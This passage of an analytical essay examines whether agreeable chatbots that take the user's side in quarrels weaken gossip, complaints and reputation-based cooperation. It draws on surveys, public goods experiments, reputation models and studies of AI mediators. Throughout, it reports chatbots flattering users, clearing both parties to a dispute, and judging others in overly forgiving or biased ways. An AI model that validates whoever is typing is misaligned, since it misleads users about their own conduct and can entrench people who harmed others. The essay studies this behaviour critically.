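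In a South Korean survey of 1,110 young jobseekers, 31% said they turn first to a friend, 26% to generative AI and 18% to family, according to 김 (2026), in *"사람보다 네가 더 좋아"…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, a news report. A recruitment company ran the survey, and respondents may have been thinking more about careers than quarrels. People who go to a chatbot first may also talk to a friend later. Anthropic found that 22% of people seeking guidance from Claude mentioned other support, but others may have had support and no reason to mention it.

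Interviews suggest that some people turn to a chatbot only after confiding in others. For *From Content to Strategy*, Wan and Hwang (2026) interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30, most of them Chinese, who had asked AI how to handle a relationship. Several described AI as a last resort. One had turned to it because other people's answers had not satisfied her. Another wanted an outside view because her female friends would "almost always take your side" and blame the man. When people like these open a chatbot, their friends may already have heard the complaint and had a chance to gossip about it.

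These interviewees hoped that AI would correct them where their friends had not. That hope may be misplaced, given how often models clear both sides of a conflict. But for some interviewees, it was friends who had flattered them, so people who take a dispute to a chatbot are not always replacing a more critical friend.

Some people who complain to a chatbot might otherwise have told no one, and in those cases the chatbot does not weaken informal enforcement. One man told Wan and Hwang that asking people for help embarrassed him and made him feel he owed them a favour, but asking AI did not. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers who rely heavily on companion chatbots, describes users who turned to the chatbots when their parents were unavailable or their friends did not know how to respond.

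But someone with nobody to tell at midnight may still have somebody to tell in the morning. Without a chatbot, Maya might lie awake and ring her sister at breakfast. If she uses one and feels at one in the morning that she has talked about it enough, the chatbot has displaced that call, though she might sincerely report that she used it only because everyone was asleep. The same study of teenagers quotes a user for whom the chatbot had made it harder for real people to meet expectations, so people can also come to prefer a chatbot they first used as a stopgap.

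*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) concludes that chatbots may add to people's social networks but do not effectively substitute for them. People can still give up friends for chatbots, even if chatbots are a poor replacement. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), one user no longer saw much need for a circle of friends, while another had used a chatbot to help with a friendship in which conversation kept fizzling out.

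### Rehearsing a complaint

Some people use chatbots to prepare for a conversation with the person they are complaining about. *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* (2026) says news coverage sometimes calls this "dry chatting". A participant in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* told a chatbot how the other person usually reacted to important conversations, and he asked for wording that would not provoke them and a way to end the talk if it went badly.

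If rehearsing with a chatbot works, people should complain directly more often, particularly those who feel they have little influence and would otherwise only gossip about the offender or avoid him. A junior employee who has practised a complaint to her manager, for example, might then make it. *How Managers Perceive AI-Assisted Conversational Training for Workplace Communication* (2025) reports that managers valued a safe place to try out difficult conversations, though one cautioned that people still need practice with other people.

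One of Wan and Hwang's interviewees had lost all her money to a scam and felt her parents blamed her. After a chatbot suggested that they had probably spoken out of worry, she explained her feelings to them. They were understanding, and she has since told them more about her life. Interviewees who thought AI had improved their relationships often came to rely on it less, some because they felt they had learned what to say.

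Such accounts show that people rehearse complaints, but not how often they then raise them with the other person. Wan and Hwang recruited people who had sought this kind of advice, and about half thought it had done little or nothing for their relationships. Someone who rehearses a complaint and then drops it may not consider the episode a rehearsal.

Rehearsing with a chatbot may also encourage people to confront an offender while replacing a conversation with a friend. People who are nervous about a confrontation often try out their complaint on a friend first, and the friend then knows about the offence. If Maya practises with a chatbot and then speaks to Tom, he hears a better complaint, but their friends may not find out about it. That is a good outcome if he starts washing up. If he doesn't, she has nobody to support her complaint, and the public goods experiments suggested that offenders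 take little notice of a single critic.

### Showing the other person the verdict

Chatbot replies sometimes reach the other party directly. A 22-year-old man in *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?* asked a chatbot to assess an argument. It told him he was in the wrong and had to apologise, and he accepted this. On other occasions the chatbot agreed with him, and he then went into the dispute more confident and told the other person, "we can ask".

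Psychotherapists quoted in *Turning to ChatGPT for relationship advice could push couples further apart* warn that using a chatbot's answer as evidence against a partner creates a two-against-one dynamic. One, Elinor Harvey, had seen a sharp increase over six months in the number of clients who mentioned AI when discussing their relationships. Therapists mostly meet couples already in difficulty, so they may see the worst cases and miss those in which the chatbot's answer helped.

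A complaint does reach the other person when someone shows them the chatbot's verdict. If Tom shows Maya the verdict on his phone, she learns that he thinks he was right and why. If he lets her read the whole conversation, she can see that he left out the three promises and tell him so. This still differs from a couple consulting a chatbot together, because Tom has chosen the facts and received an answer before Maya says anything.

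She can also type her own version into a chatbot. Since models so often clear both parties, each flatmate could easily end up with a verdict in her favour. A mutual friend could help by asking them both about the pans, but only if one of them has told her about the quarrel.

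## From single conversations to a whole population

If Maya and Tom are each told they are right, their quarrel lasts, but the rule about washing up survives. The rule weakens only if this happens in many flats and other people don't make up for it. Nobody has measured whether this is happening, so the calculations that follow are illustrative and use assumed inputs. They show what the answer depends on but don't predict it.

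### Adding up small effects

If people discuss three in ten of their conflicts with a validating chatbot, and this lowers their willingness to repair those conflicts by 10%, then their average willingness to repair falls by 0.3 × 10%, or 3%, assuming nothing changes in the other seven. This table shows how the illustrative figure changes with the share of conflicts discussed and the size of the effect.

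| Assumed share of conflicts discussed with a chatbot | If willingness falls 5% in those | If it falls 10% | If it falls 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 1.5% | 3% | 8.4% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% | 16.8% |

The 10% and 28% are the differences Cheng and colleagues found between approval and disapproval, for people's own conflicts and imagined ones respectively. The 5% is the effect of approval if it caused only half of the 10% difference. The shares in the first column are guesses because the available figures are for conversations or users, not quarrels.

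Even 3% may be too high for that level of use, because it applies the experimental effect to every conflict people discuss. Participants in the experiments had upset somebody or imagined that they had, but many real users are in Maya's position and have little to repair. If only half of the conversations involve an offender, and the others have no effect on repair, the average falls by 1.5% instead of 3%.

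Ratings of willingness may also understate the effect on apologies. In the letters that participants wrote about their own conflicts, 75% apologised or admitted fault after disapproval and 50% after approval. If real apologies follow the same pattern, and everyone would otherwise have heard disapproval, that share falls from 75% to 67.5% when three in ten offenders hear approval instead. The second assumption exaggerates the drop, since many friends would have approved too.

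Multiplication also leaves out how people's reactions combine. Suppose three friends know about Tom's pans, each with an independent 50% chance of objecting, and chatbots make each of them 10% less likely to object, which lowers that chance to 45%. If one objection is enough to change Tom's behaviour, the chance that he changes falls by about 5%, from 87.5% to 83.4%. If he needs to hear two objections, it falls by 15%, and if he needs all three, by 27%. The public goods experiment by Masclet and colleagues suggested that people respond to disapproval mainly when several others share it. If so, a small drop in each friend's chance of objecting could cause a larger drop in the chance that Tom changes.

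### How much gossip a group could lose

Chatbots could also weaken enforcement by taking the place of gossip. In the model by Kawakatsu and colleagues, free riders can spread if the duration of gossip, τ, is below a critical value, τ*. Assume that chatbots absorb a share f of the conversations that carry gossip and that these are typical conversations. The duration of gossip falls to (1 − f) × τ, and cooperation fails only once

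f > 1 − τ*/τ.

A group that gossips twice the critical amount has τ*/τ = 1/2, so it could lose half of its gossip without letting free riders spread. A group that only just exceeds the critical amount could lose almost none.

The margin also depends on how much people gain from cooperating. Under Stern Judging with a 2% error rate, as in the earlier examples, a group with τ = 0.4 could lose 72% of its gossip if help is worth five times what the helper gives up, but only 21% if help is worth twice what the helper gives up. Everyday favours such as washing up are probably closer to the second case.

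Cooperation can decline long before it fails in this sense. Murase and Hilbe give a formula that links the duration of gossip to the share of good opinions, which equals the share of the time that people help. The next table applies the formula to an illustrative group that starts with τ = 1 and in which help is worth five times what the helper gives up.

| Assumed share of gossip lost | How often people help |
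|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 30% | 88% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 70% | 66% |
| 89% (critical point) | 56% |

Losing the first tenth of the gossip makes a difference of only about one percentage point, while going from 50% to 70% lost makes a difference of 12 points. A group might therefore see little change at first and wrongly conclude that it could do without the gossip. Gossip can vanish "without effect" only in the sense that its loss doesn't change whether free riders can spread.

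The share of gossip that chatbots absorb may be small. In the Dutch diary study by Dores Cruz and colleagues, only 14.8% of gossip concerned a broken norm. If chatbots absorbed a quarter of that gossip and no other, f would be about 4%, which would make little difference in the table.

Losing gossip would matter more if people also judged one another less accurately, for example because they heard more confident one-sided stories. Suppose a group again has twice the critical amount of gossip, and help is worth five times what the helper gives up. If the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, the group could lose only 32% of its gossip before free riders spread, instead of 50%. A fivefold rise in errors is a large assumption. These errors are also random, whereas one-sided stories produce mistakes that favour the teller.

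### Why the lost conversations may not be typical

Some conversations bring opinions together much more than others. Suppose everyone in Maya's circle relies on one mutual friend for news, and each person has a 45% chance of asking her about Tom. In the model, this has the same effect as twice the critical amount of scattered gossip. But two people come to agree through her only if both ask, so her influence depends on the square of that chance. Free riders can spread once the chance falls below 33%, which happens when about 27% of these conversations are lost, compared with 50% for scattered gossip.

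Some complaints could move to chatbots without weakening enforcement. If Maya has already told her sister about the pans nine times, the tenth complaint adds almost nothing to what anyone knows about Tom. Taking it to a chatbot might spare her sister from hearing it again and leave enforcement unchanged. People may take many such complaints to chatbots, which are available at any hour and can discuss the same subject repeatedly.

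Losing some complaints may do no harm. In simulations by Testori and colleagues, one-sided venting reduced cooperation when people could not choose their partners, as in an office. The friend with the spare room would still want the warning, though.

A second witness may be especially valuable. *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review, cites evidence from Hess and Hagen that people believe gossip more when it comes from several independent sources. If Tom's last flatmate had the same trouble with him but told only a chatbot, the friend would never hear the report that could have convinced her. Dores Cruz and colleagues found no such effect in daily life, where listeners tended to believe a single report anyway, so a second witness may matter mainly when listeners doubt the first.

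### When each side hears that it was right

Chatbots could reduce agreement even if people gossiped as much as ever. When researchers gave models both sides of the same conflict, the models often cleared both parties. If that happens to Maya and Tom, their opinions of the quarrel move further apart.

This does not by itself reduce opinion synchronisation, which concerns people's opinions of somebody else. Murase and Hilbe's model leaves out people's opinions of themselves because those opinions don't affect anyone's behaviour in it. Tom's approving chatbot would matter in the model only if its verdict influenced his friends. He might tell them the story with more confidence, or stop admitting that he had made promises. Maya might do the same, and their friends could then split into two camps.

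*Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* uses a model to show that cooperation can fall sharply when a population splits into two gossip groups. Under Stern Judging, with help worth twice what the helper gives up, cooperation falls from 93% with one group to 71% with two. With two groups, people think well of 97% of their own group but only 47% of the other. Under Simple Standing, a more lenient norm, those shares are 96% and 90%, so the split does much less harm.

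These groups disagree only because they happen to see different events or make different mistakes. Chatbots that side with whoever is typing could worsen the disagreement by backing both sides of the same quarrel. According to *Mechanistic model shows how much gossip is needed to foster social cooperation*, Kawakatsu has said that future research could examine which conditions cause a rift in how people view an individual.

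### A chatbot as a common judge

A chatbot that gave Maya and Tom the same verdict could have the opposite effect. In *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021) studied a similar arrangement, in which a small panel observes how people behave and announces everyone's standing. People who rely on the panel stop disagreeing about one another, as in models of public assessment.

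A strict panel calls someone good only if every member thinks so, while a tolerant one requires only one favourable opinion. In simulations with 50 people, strict panels produced the most cooperation under Stern Judging and Simple Standing. Tolerant panels did best under Image Scoring and Shunning, a rule that condemns anyone who deals with a person in bad standing, whatever they do. Two members were usually enough. Even where tolerant panels were the worse choice, they produced more cooperation than people judging privately without considering one another's point of view. A lenient common judge may therefore lead to more cooperation than having no common judge.

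People in the model can also choose whether to follow the panel. Those who do earn more because they less often help people who will not help them in return, and others copy them. People might similarly come to rely on a shared chatbot without anyone requiring it.

In principle, a chatbot could play this role even if only a minority of people used it. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, it is enough for a third of people to consult the same source about each person, if help is worth five times what the helper gives up. The illustration assumes that a third of Tom's circle asks one chatbot about him, and that they all get the same answer and believe it.

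The second of these assumptions is the weakest. The panel watches what people do and announces one verdict to everybody, while a chatbot hears one person's account and answers in private. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested whether models at least give consistent verdicts when the facts stay the same. They rewrote 2,939 dilemmas from r/AmITheAsshole in various ways and asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, who was at fault.

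Trivial edits changed the verdict in 7.5% of cases, which was little more than the models' ordinary inconsistency. Changing the point of view, for example by retelling a first-person story in the third person, altered it in 24.3%. Some of these changes were small, such as from blaming one party to blaming both. But they suggest that a mutual friend might get a different verdict than Tom would, even if both described the quarrel equally accurately.

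The way the researchers asked for a verdict had an even larger effect. They asked for the explanation before the verdict, put the instructions in a separate message from the story, or gave the story with no instructions. Only 35.7% of verdicts were the same under all three methods. Models also blamed narrators more when they admitted to having behaved the same way before. Tom would therefore do better to leave out his earlier promises, which gives him a reason to be less honest with a chatbot that depends on his honesty.

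Radzvilavicius and colleagues mention a similar danger with empathy. In their model, cooperation can recover without a panel if observers judge a person's behaviour by that person's own view of the recipient. An empathetic observer would excuse Tom's friend for refusing him a room if the friend sincerely thought badly of him. But someone who wants to avoid helping could falsely claim to think badly of everybody. A chatbot that accepts each user's account without question can be deceived in the same way.

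### Whose norms the judge would apply

*How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a theory of AI advice and indirect reciprocity. The researchers gave 21 models 43,200 short descriptions of one person, the donor, helping another or refusing to. Each description included the recipient's standing, and the model had to call the donor good or bad. The researchers then simulated populations in which everyone adopted the same model's verdicts.

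Nearly all the models rated helping someone in good standing as good and refusing as bad. Most also rated helping someone in bad standing as good, but they differed on whether refusing was bad, which put them between Image Scoring and Simple Standing. The table shows how often people cooperated under four pure rules when everyone held the same opinions and help was worth five times what the helper gave up.

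| Rule for judging others | Rate of cooperation |
|---|---|
| Stern Judging | 96% |
| Simple Standing | 75% |
| Image Scoring | 51% |
| Shunning | 24% |

Only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B judged by a rule close to Stern Judging. It produced the most cooperation when opinions were public and almost none when they were private. Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to Image Scoring, which ignores the recipient's standing and so leaves less to disagree about. It therefore produced a moderate amount of cooperation in both cases. The best judge depends on whether people hear one another's verdicts. Since people usually consult chatbots in private, Llama could be the worst choice.

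GPT-4o's verdicts were close to Simple Standing overall but led to little cooperation. Pires and colleagues attribute the low cooperation to the model's occasional approval of people who refused to help someone in good standing. This is the closest the simulations come to a chatbot that clears offenders, and it suggests that even occasional mistaken approvals can matter. However, the model always judged other people and never the person asking, so the study did not test sycophancy. It also assumed that everyone fully accepts a single model's verdict, and newer models have since replaced those it tested.

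In *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested two later models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, as judges of a three-player public goods game. Their mathematical analysis had found 128 combinations of rules that sustain especially high cooperation. All of them require players to contribute when both of the others are in good standing. They also require players in good standing to withhold their contribution when exactly one of the others is not in good standing, which stops free riders from becoming established.

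Both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of holding back, regardless of the other players' standing. When the researchers explained that a good rule should resist free riding, the models became more willing to approve of holding back, especially if both of the other players were in bad standing, but they still seldom approved when only one was. Wei and colleagues call such judges "overly forgiving". In the same way, a chatbot might tell the friend that refusing Tom the room was unkind, and so discourage her from imposing a sanction he deserved.

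A shared judge could also be consistently unfair. Pires and colleagues found that nearly all the models they tested judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background that their names suggested. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) reports a bias in favour of women that general leniency does not explain. Such a bias could lead everyone to agree that Tom was more to blame than he was. In the models of reputation, agreement on a wrong opinion can still support cooperation, even though it would be unfair to Tom.

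Pires and colleagues point out that the models' norms are a by-product of training, and that communities with different norms did not help design them. People in different countries disagree about whether to confront an offender, gossip or do nothing, and a single chatbot could override those differences. Its norms could also change when the company updates it. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave very different judgments, although they came from the same company and had similar ethical aims. If people instead used several chatbots with different norms, they could end up in separate camps again.

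### What could offset the effect

Whatever a chatbot tells Tom, he still has to live with Maya, and she can stop cooking for him. Ibrahim and colleagues found that people who used an approving chatbot for three weeks spent as much time with others as those who used a neutral one. If this holds more widely, offenders will keep meeting the people they have wronged. This contact protects informal enforcement least where people seldom meet again, which is also where reputation matters most.

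Friends may compensate by gossiping more. If chatbots absorbed 30% of a group's gossip, the remaining conversations would have to increase by 43% to restore the original amount (1/0.7 ≈ 1.43). A friend who notices that Tom has become harder to live with may start asking other people about him. But she may not notice, or she may leave the asking to someone else, as the second-order free-rider problem predicts. No study has measured whether people gossip more when others gossip less.

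Chatbots can also add to enforcement by helping people rehearse complaints they would otherwise have kept to themselves. Including this in the simple addition means subtracting the conflicts that chatbots help to resolve from those they leave unrepaired. If 3% more conflicts ended in repair because people rehearsed their complaints, and 3% fewer did because offenders felt justified, the average would not change. There could still be a shift from people who are reluctant to confront their critics to people who are good at stating their case.

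### What could amplify it

People copy the enforcement they see. If each objection that disappears leads others to drop k more, and each of those has the same effect, an initial 3% fall in objections grows to 3% / (1 − k), which is 3.75% if k is 0.2 and 6% if k is 0.5. If k reached 1, the decline would continue until hardly anyone objected.

Nobody has measured k, but the experiment by Désilets and colleagues suggests that it is well below 1. Participants in the gossip group saw other people choose gossip in 15 of 22 cases, yet their own estimated probability of choosing it rose by only 3.4 percentage points. But those other people were strangers, and people may copy their friends more readily. Participants also saw more punishment than usual, so their results don't show how people respond to seeing less. Most of their own choices at the start were to do nothing, so there may be little visible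 enforcement to lose in ordinary life.

Young people could be affected more because they are still learning what others expect. *Children are sensitive to the number of sources when relying on gossip* describes an experiment by Shinohara and colleagues in which seven-year-olds, but not five-year-olds, took negative gossip into account when sharing resources. Children apparently learn to use reputations over several years. A teenager who takes most quarrels to an agreeable chatbot may hear fewer objections from friends and later be less practised at objecting when a friend is in the wrong. The effect would then outlast the original conversations and reach people who never used a chatbot. But teenagers also hear from parents, teachers and the people they upset, and no study has followed them long enough to test this.

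A decline could also be hard to reverse. In Wei and colleagues' analysis, 12 of the 128 successful combinations of rules have a tipping point. If too few people are in good standing, those in bad standing rarely meet anyone who could help them recover, and almost everyone ends up in bad standing. Returning errors to their earlier level may not undo this. The tipping point appears only when good standing is hard to regain, and the researchers could remove it by making mistaken bad judgements less common relative to mistaken good ones.

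Chatbots could shift that balance in either direction. If a chatbot wrongly clears Tom, it adds a mistaken favourable judgement, which makes free riders harder to spot but also helps a distrustful group recover. If it persuades Maya that Tom despises her, it adds a mistaken unfavourable judgement, which does more harm if she passes it on to their friends.

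## Whether weaker enforcement would be a loss

Informal enforcement protects Maya when Tom's friends tell him to wash up. It can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, or who have broken a rule that deserved to be broken. If chatbots weakened all informal enforcement, some of those people would be better off. Whether this would be a loss overall depends on whom people punish and for what, and on whether AI could supply a substitute.

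### Punishing people who cooperate

Fehr and Gächter's students mostly fined free riders. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, found that people in other places often fine cooperators too. They ran a similar public goods game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without, and each token a player spent on a fine took three from the person fined.

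Students in all 16 cities fined free riders by fairly similar amounts. The cities differed much more in antisocial punishment, the researchers' term for fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. This was rare in Boston and most common in Muscat and Athens. In some cities, students fined generous players as heavily as free riders.

| City | Average contribution without fines, out of 20 tokens | Average contribution with fines |
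|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Istanbul | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

Students in Muscat contributed slightly more than students in Boston when there were no fines, but little more than half as much as the Boston students when there were. Fines raised contributions in 11 of the 16 cities and made no clear difference in the other five. Contributions were much lower in cities with more antisocial punishment (a correlation of −0.90), and within each city, groups with more of it also contributed less.

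Revenge probably explains part of this. Players fined in one round handed out more antisocial punishment in the next. The fines were anonymous, but a free rider could guess that the big contributors had imposed them. Low contributors may also have resented generous players for making them look bad, a reaction psychologists call do-gooder derogation.

Antisocial punishment was heavier in countries where people were more tolerant of tax evasion and fare dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal sanctions may work better alongside effective courts and police than as a substitute for them. The economist Herbert Gintis also saw a link with democracy, but National Geographic's *Punishing slackers and do-gooders* points out that China had little antisocial punishment despite scoring poorly on political rights.

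The table suggests that a group whose members often punish its most generous people might lose little if they punished less. But most of the students were strangers to one another, so the table does not show how people in Athens treat their flatmates.

### When offenders hit back

In those games, nobody could tell who had fined them. Tom knows that Maya complained about his pans, and he can retaliate. The working paper *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added this possibility by letting players see who had fined them and fine those people back.

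Players retaliated against 30% of fines in fixed groups and 25% in groups that the researcher reshuffled every round. Players in fixed groups contributed an average of 8.4 tokens out of 20, which was more than the 3.5 without fines but much less than the 14.8 in a separate session with fines and no retaliation. Their average had fallen to 2.7 by the last round. Only 30% of players in fixed groups contributed more after a fine, compared with 89% in Fehr and Gächter's experiment.

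Players also imposed fewer fines than Fehr and Gächter's had, although they had more free riding to punish. Spending on fines and retaliation left fixed groups worse off than having no fines in six of the ten rounds. The working paper covers only six fixed groups, but the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports the same pattern. Cooperators became less willing to punish, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment. More time may not help, since Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models in which punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings when people can retaliate, even in the long run.

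Validation from a chatbot could make retaliation more likely, since someone who is sure he did nothing wrong has more reason to resent a rebuke. Nobody seems to have tested this. But if Maya complains to a chatbot instead of to Tom, her complaint cannot provoke him. In a group where every complaint starts a feud, avoiding feuds may matter more than the lost enforcement.

### False stories and unjust rules

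Gossip can get people punished for things they never did. Wu and colleagues point out that a false bad reputation can lead to behaviour that seems to confirm it. Suppose a rival falsely tells the friend with the spare room that Tom stole from his last flatmate. She turns cold and refuses him a small favour. Tom finds her unfriendly and refuses her next request, which she takes as proof that the story was true. Two people who would have got on well now treat each other badly, and Tom can't correct the story because he doesn't know about it.

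False gossip was rare in the experiments described earlier, but listeners in the Dutch diary study believed almost everything they heard, so even a few lies could do serious harm. Wu and colleagues add that people may copy lying that benefits the speaker, so it may become more common. The rival's lie would have harmed nobody if only a chatbot had heard it.

Informal sanctions also uphold rules that protect nobody. In the survey by Eriksson and colleagues, disapproval of a behaviour was linked to approval of sanctions even when the behaviour was merely odd, such as wearing headphones at a funeral. People apparently want to punish what their group disapproves of, even when it does little harm. The disapproval that gets Tom to the sink can also keep a woman in a violent marriage if her relatives regard divorce as a disgrace.

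People with little power may suffer most from informal enforcement. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people punished outsiders more harshly than members of their own group for breaking a norm. Molho and colleagues found that people who feel they have influence confront offenders more. Nikiforakis suspects that free riders are often stronger than the people they exploit, who then keep quiet for fear of retaliation. A junior employee, for example, risks her job by rebuking her manager, who can rebuke her fairly safely. This evidence is indirect, because none of these studies measured who receives the most sanctions in daily life.

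Less gossip might spare the junior employee some unfair talk, but it would also weaken one of the few sanctions she can use against the manager, so it is unclear whether she would be better off.

### The same reply to two people

Suppose Priya, who works in a warehouse, reports a colleague for stealing stock, and he loses his job. Her other coworkers stop eating lunch with her. One tells her she has ruined a man with children over a few boxes. They believe workers should not inform on one another, and they enforce this norm much as Tom's friends might enforce the one about washing up. Do-gooder derogation may add to their hostility, particularly if some of them have taken stock themselves.

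Daniel tells everyone at a dinner party that his friend Sam has been in rehab, because he thinks Sam should be open about it. Sam leaves in tears. If Daniel rang any of the other guests, they would tell him to apologise.

That night, Priya and Daniel each tell a chatbot that they were honest about something important and that everyone now treats them as the villain. The chatbot tells both of them that honesty takes courage and that they have nothing to apologise for.

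Priya needed this reply because it may keep her from withdrawing her report or deciding that she did something shameful. Daniel needed to hear the opposite, and Sam may now never get an apology. The reply also changes Daniel's situation more than Priya's. It relieves some of her doubt, but her colleagues still shun her. The main sanction Daniel faced was a friend's objection, which he avoids altogether if he talks to the chatbot instead of calling anyone.

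Priya would gain more if her colleagues took their complaints about her to chatbots, because fewer people would hear that she was an informer. But if one of them asked whether it was wrong to stop sitting with her, an agreeable chatbot might call his anger understandable, and he would keep avoiding her. A chatbot that sides with its users will also side with those who enforce bad norms.

### What a chatbot can learn from one side

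The chatbot could start by asking Priya and Daniel what they had been honest about. Reporting a theft is very different from revealing a friend's medical history, and the chatbot would probably respond differently to each once it had their answers. It still couldn't tell whether Priya had accused the right man, or whether Sam had asked Daniel to keep the matter private. Questions can bring out facts that a user forgot to mention, but not facts that the user doesn't know or wants to hide.

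Making chatbots less agreeable does not solve this problem. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) presents an AI system that prepares one party for mediation, and tests it on an imaginary dispute among three flatmates over chores, noise and guests. In the first study, 38 students spent eight to ten minutes talking to either the AI or a professional mediator. The AI affirmed the student in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the mediators.

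Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI considered the disputed issues slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on a five-point scale), while those who had talked to a mediator considered them less important (by 0.36 points). Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI entrenched people, although the groups were small and affirmation was not the only difference between the AI and the mediators.

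They then told the AI to challenge vague answers and to ask questions such as what would happen if a flatmate saw things completely differently. In a second study with 22 students, only 16.8% of its messages were affirming. Developers can reduce affirmation with fairly simple instructions, but the AI may still not affirm the right people. It might press Daniel to think about Sam, and press Priya just as hard to sympathise with the colleagues who are shunning her.

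One-sided conversations can still help. Laura Vowels and colleagues tested a chatbot called Amanda on people with a non-abusive relationship conflict. One session was as beneficial as an established writing exercise, according to Scimex's *Can a chatbot help couples through their disagreements?* (2025). The study had no group that did neither, so some participants might have improved anyway. The result also suggests that people can get much of the benefit by writing about a conflict without getting a reply.

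### AI that hears both sides

An AI that heard from both Daniel and Sam would have a better chance of finding out what happened. The best-known early example is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues described in 2024. Members of a group wrote their opinions on issues such as Brexit, immigration or the minimum wage. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them, and revised the leading one after members criticised it. According to TechRadar's *Will LLMs become the ultimate mediators for better and for worse?*, the results were promising. But the participants disagreed about policy, and none of them wanted an apology from another.

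In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested AI mediators in something closer to a quarrel. Each of 164 people played an online seller whose customer, played by an AI, wanted a refund for a basketball jersey. Each side had already posted a bad review of the other. A GPT-5 model mediated some of the disputes, an untrained person mediated others, and the rest had no mediator.

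| Mediator | Disputes that ended without a deal | Share of opportunities at which the mediator suggested a trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 47% | 38% |
| Untrained person | 58% | 7% |
| None | 54% | – |

The differences in how often people reached a deal could easily be due to chance. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI stepped in, but not after human mediators did. When the two sides cared about different things, the AI seemed to help them find deals that suited both, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance. Both kinds of mediator could see how much each side cared about each issue, information that people in a real dispute might hide.

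AI can also step in while two people are arguing. *SpeakSoftly* (Chan, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a chat app for couples that holds back an aggressive message and suggests a gentler one. It can also help each partner work out what the other feels and needs. In simulated conflicts, 31 people rated their communication higher with the most supportive version (a median of 5.71 out of seven) than without help (5.00), and they reported more reflection and empathy.

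Seven couples then used the app in real conflicts over four weeks. Some participants said they had no patience for long messages in a heated argument and preferred a brief prompt. Chan and colleagues chose not to have the AI decide who was right, because partners may compete for the verdict and make the quarrel worse.

None of these studies compared AI with a trained mediator handling a real quarrel between two people. Human mediators seem to help. In *Improved conflict resolution in romantic couples in mediation compared to negotiation* (2020), 38 couples discussed a recurring disagreement with a mediator or by themselves, and those with a mediator resolved it better. There is even less evidence about AI in disputes between colleagues, which Bergen and Kraus list as future work.

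Courts have begun to use AI for disputes. The State Justice Institute's *AI Software Gives Boost to Diversion Programs* describes software for a Pennsylvania court's programme that helps people settle consumer debt cases. The American Arbitration Association's *Building an AI-Powered Case Diversion System for Lancaster County* (2025) reports that the parties settled 128 of the 420 eligible cases filed from January to August 2024, before the software was available. These figures provide a useful baseline but do not show whether the AI helps.

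### What mediation cannot replace

A mediator can explain to Daniel how the evening looked to Sam, and can propose that he apologise and promise not to discuss Sam's health again. This is much of what a good friend would do. But Daniel also cares what his friends think of him, and an AI's disapproval may not matter to him in the same way. *Scaffolded Vulnerability* reports a study of 36 couples in which a chatbot helped partners tell each other about themselves, but they grew closer only when it also prompted them to respond to each other. The couples were not in a dispute, but the result suggests that a partner's response can matter more than the chatbot's.

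Mediation also doesn't warn other people, and it may even remove a warning that already exists. In the jersey dispute, some of the AI's proposals had both sides change or withdraw their bad reviews. That might end the quarrel, but the next customer would learn less about the seller. Maya and Tom could agree that he will wash up and she will stop complaining to their friends. If he later goes back to his old habits, the friend with the spare room will not have heard about them.

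Tom also has to agree to mediation. He benefits from leaving the pans to Maya, so he may have no reason to negotiate unless he fears losing her goodwill or his reputation. Mediation may therefore work best where informal sanctions are still strong enough to make offenders take part.

Looking for a compromise can also be unjust. A neutral mediator might suggest that Priya withdraw her report in return for her colleagues' company at lunch. If both sides accepted, the thief would go unpunished.

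### Friction, relief and the content of the norm

People can want to keep social friction, as Perry does, without believing that friends are always right. Daniel can reject a friend's objection. The objection is a mild sanction, and it may save him from a harsher one, since friends who never tell him that he has hurt them may stop inviting him. Friction can also change bad norms. If one of Priya's colleagues tells the others to stop shunning her, that is an informal sanction too, and she would have no such defender in a workplace where nobody objected to anything.

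Relief from social pressure matters most to someone whose confidants all share an unjust norm. A gay teenager in a village that condemns homosexuality may have nobody safe to tell, so a chatbot that cannot gossip about him or shun him could be a great help. Unjust sanctions can also do far more harm than fair ones prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that four in five informal sanctions are deserved and that each of these prevents one unit of harm. Losing all informal sanctions would still be a gain if each undeserved one did more than four units of harm, and being cast out by one's family is much more than four times as bad as having to scrub someone else's pans.

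Both arguments can be right about different norms. Less pressure to keep promises would be a loss, and less pressure to stay silent about theft would be a gain. But giving everyone an agreeable chatbot doesn't let anyone choose to weaken only the bad norms, so the practical effect depends on which sanctions disappear first.

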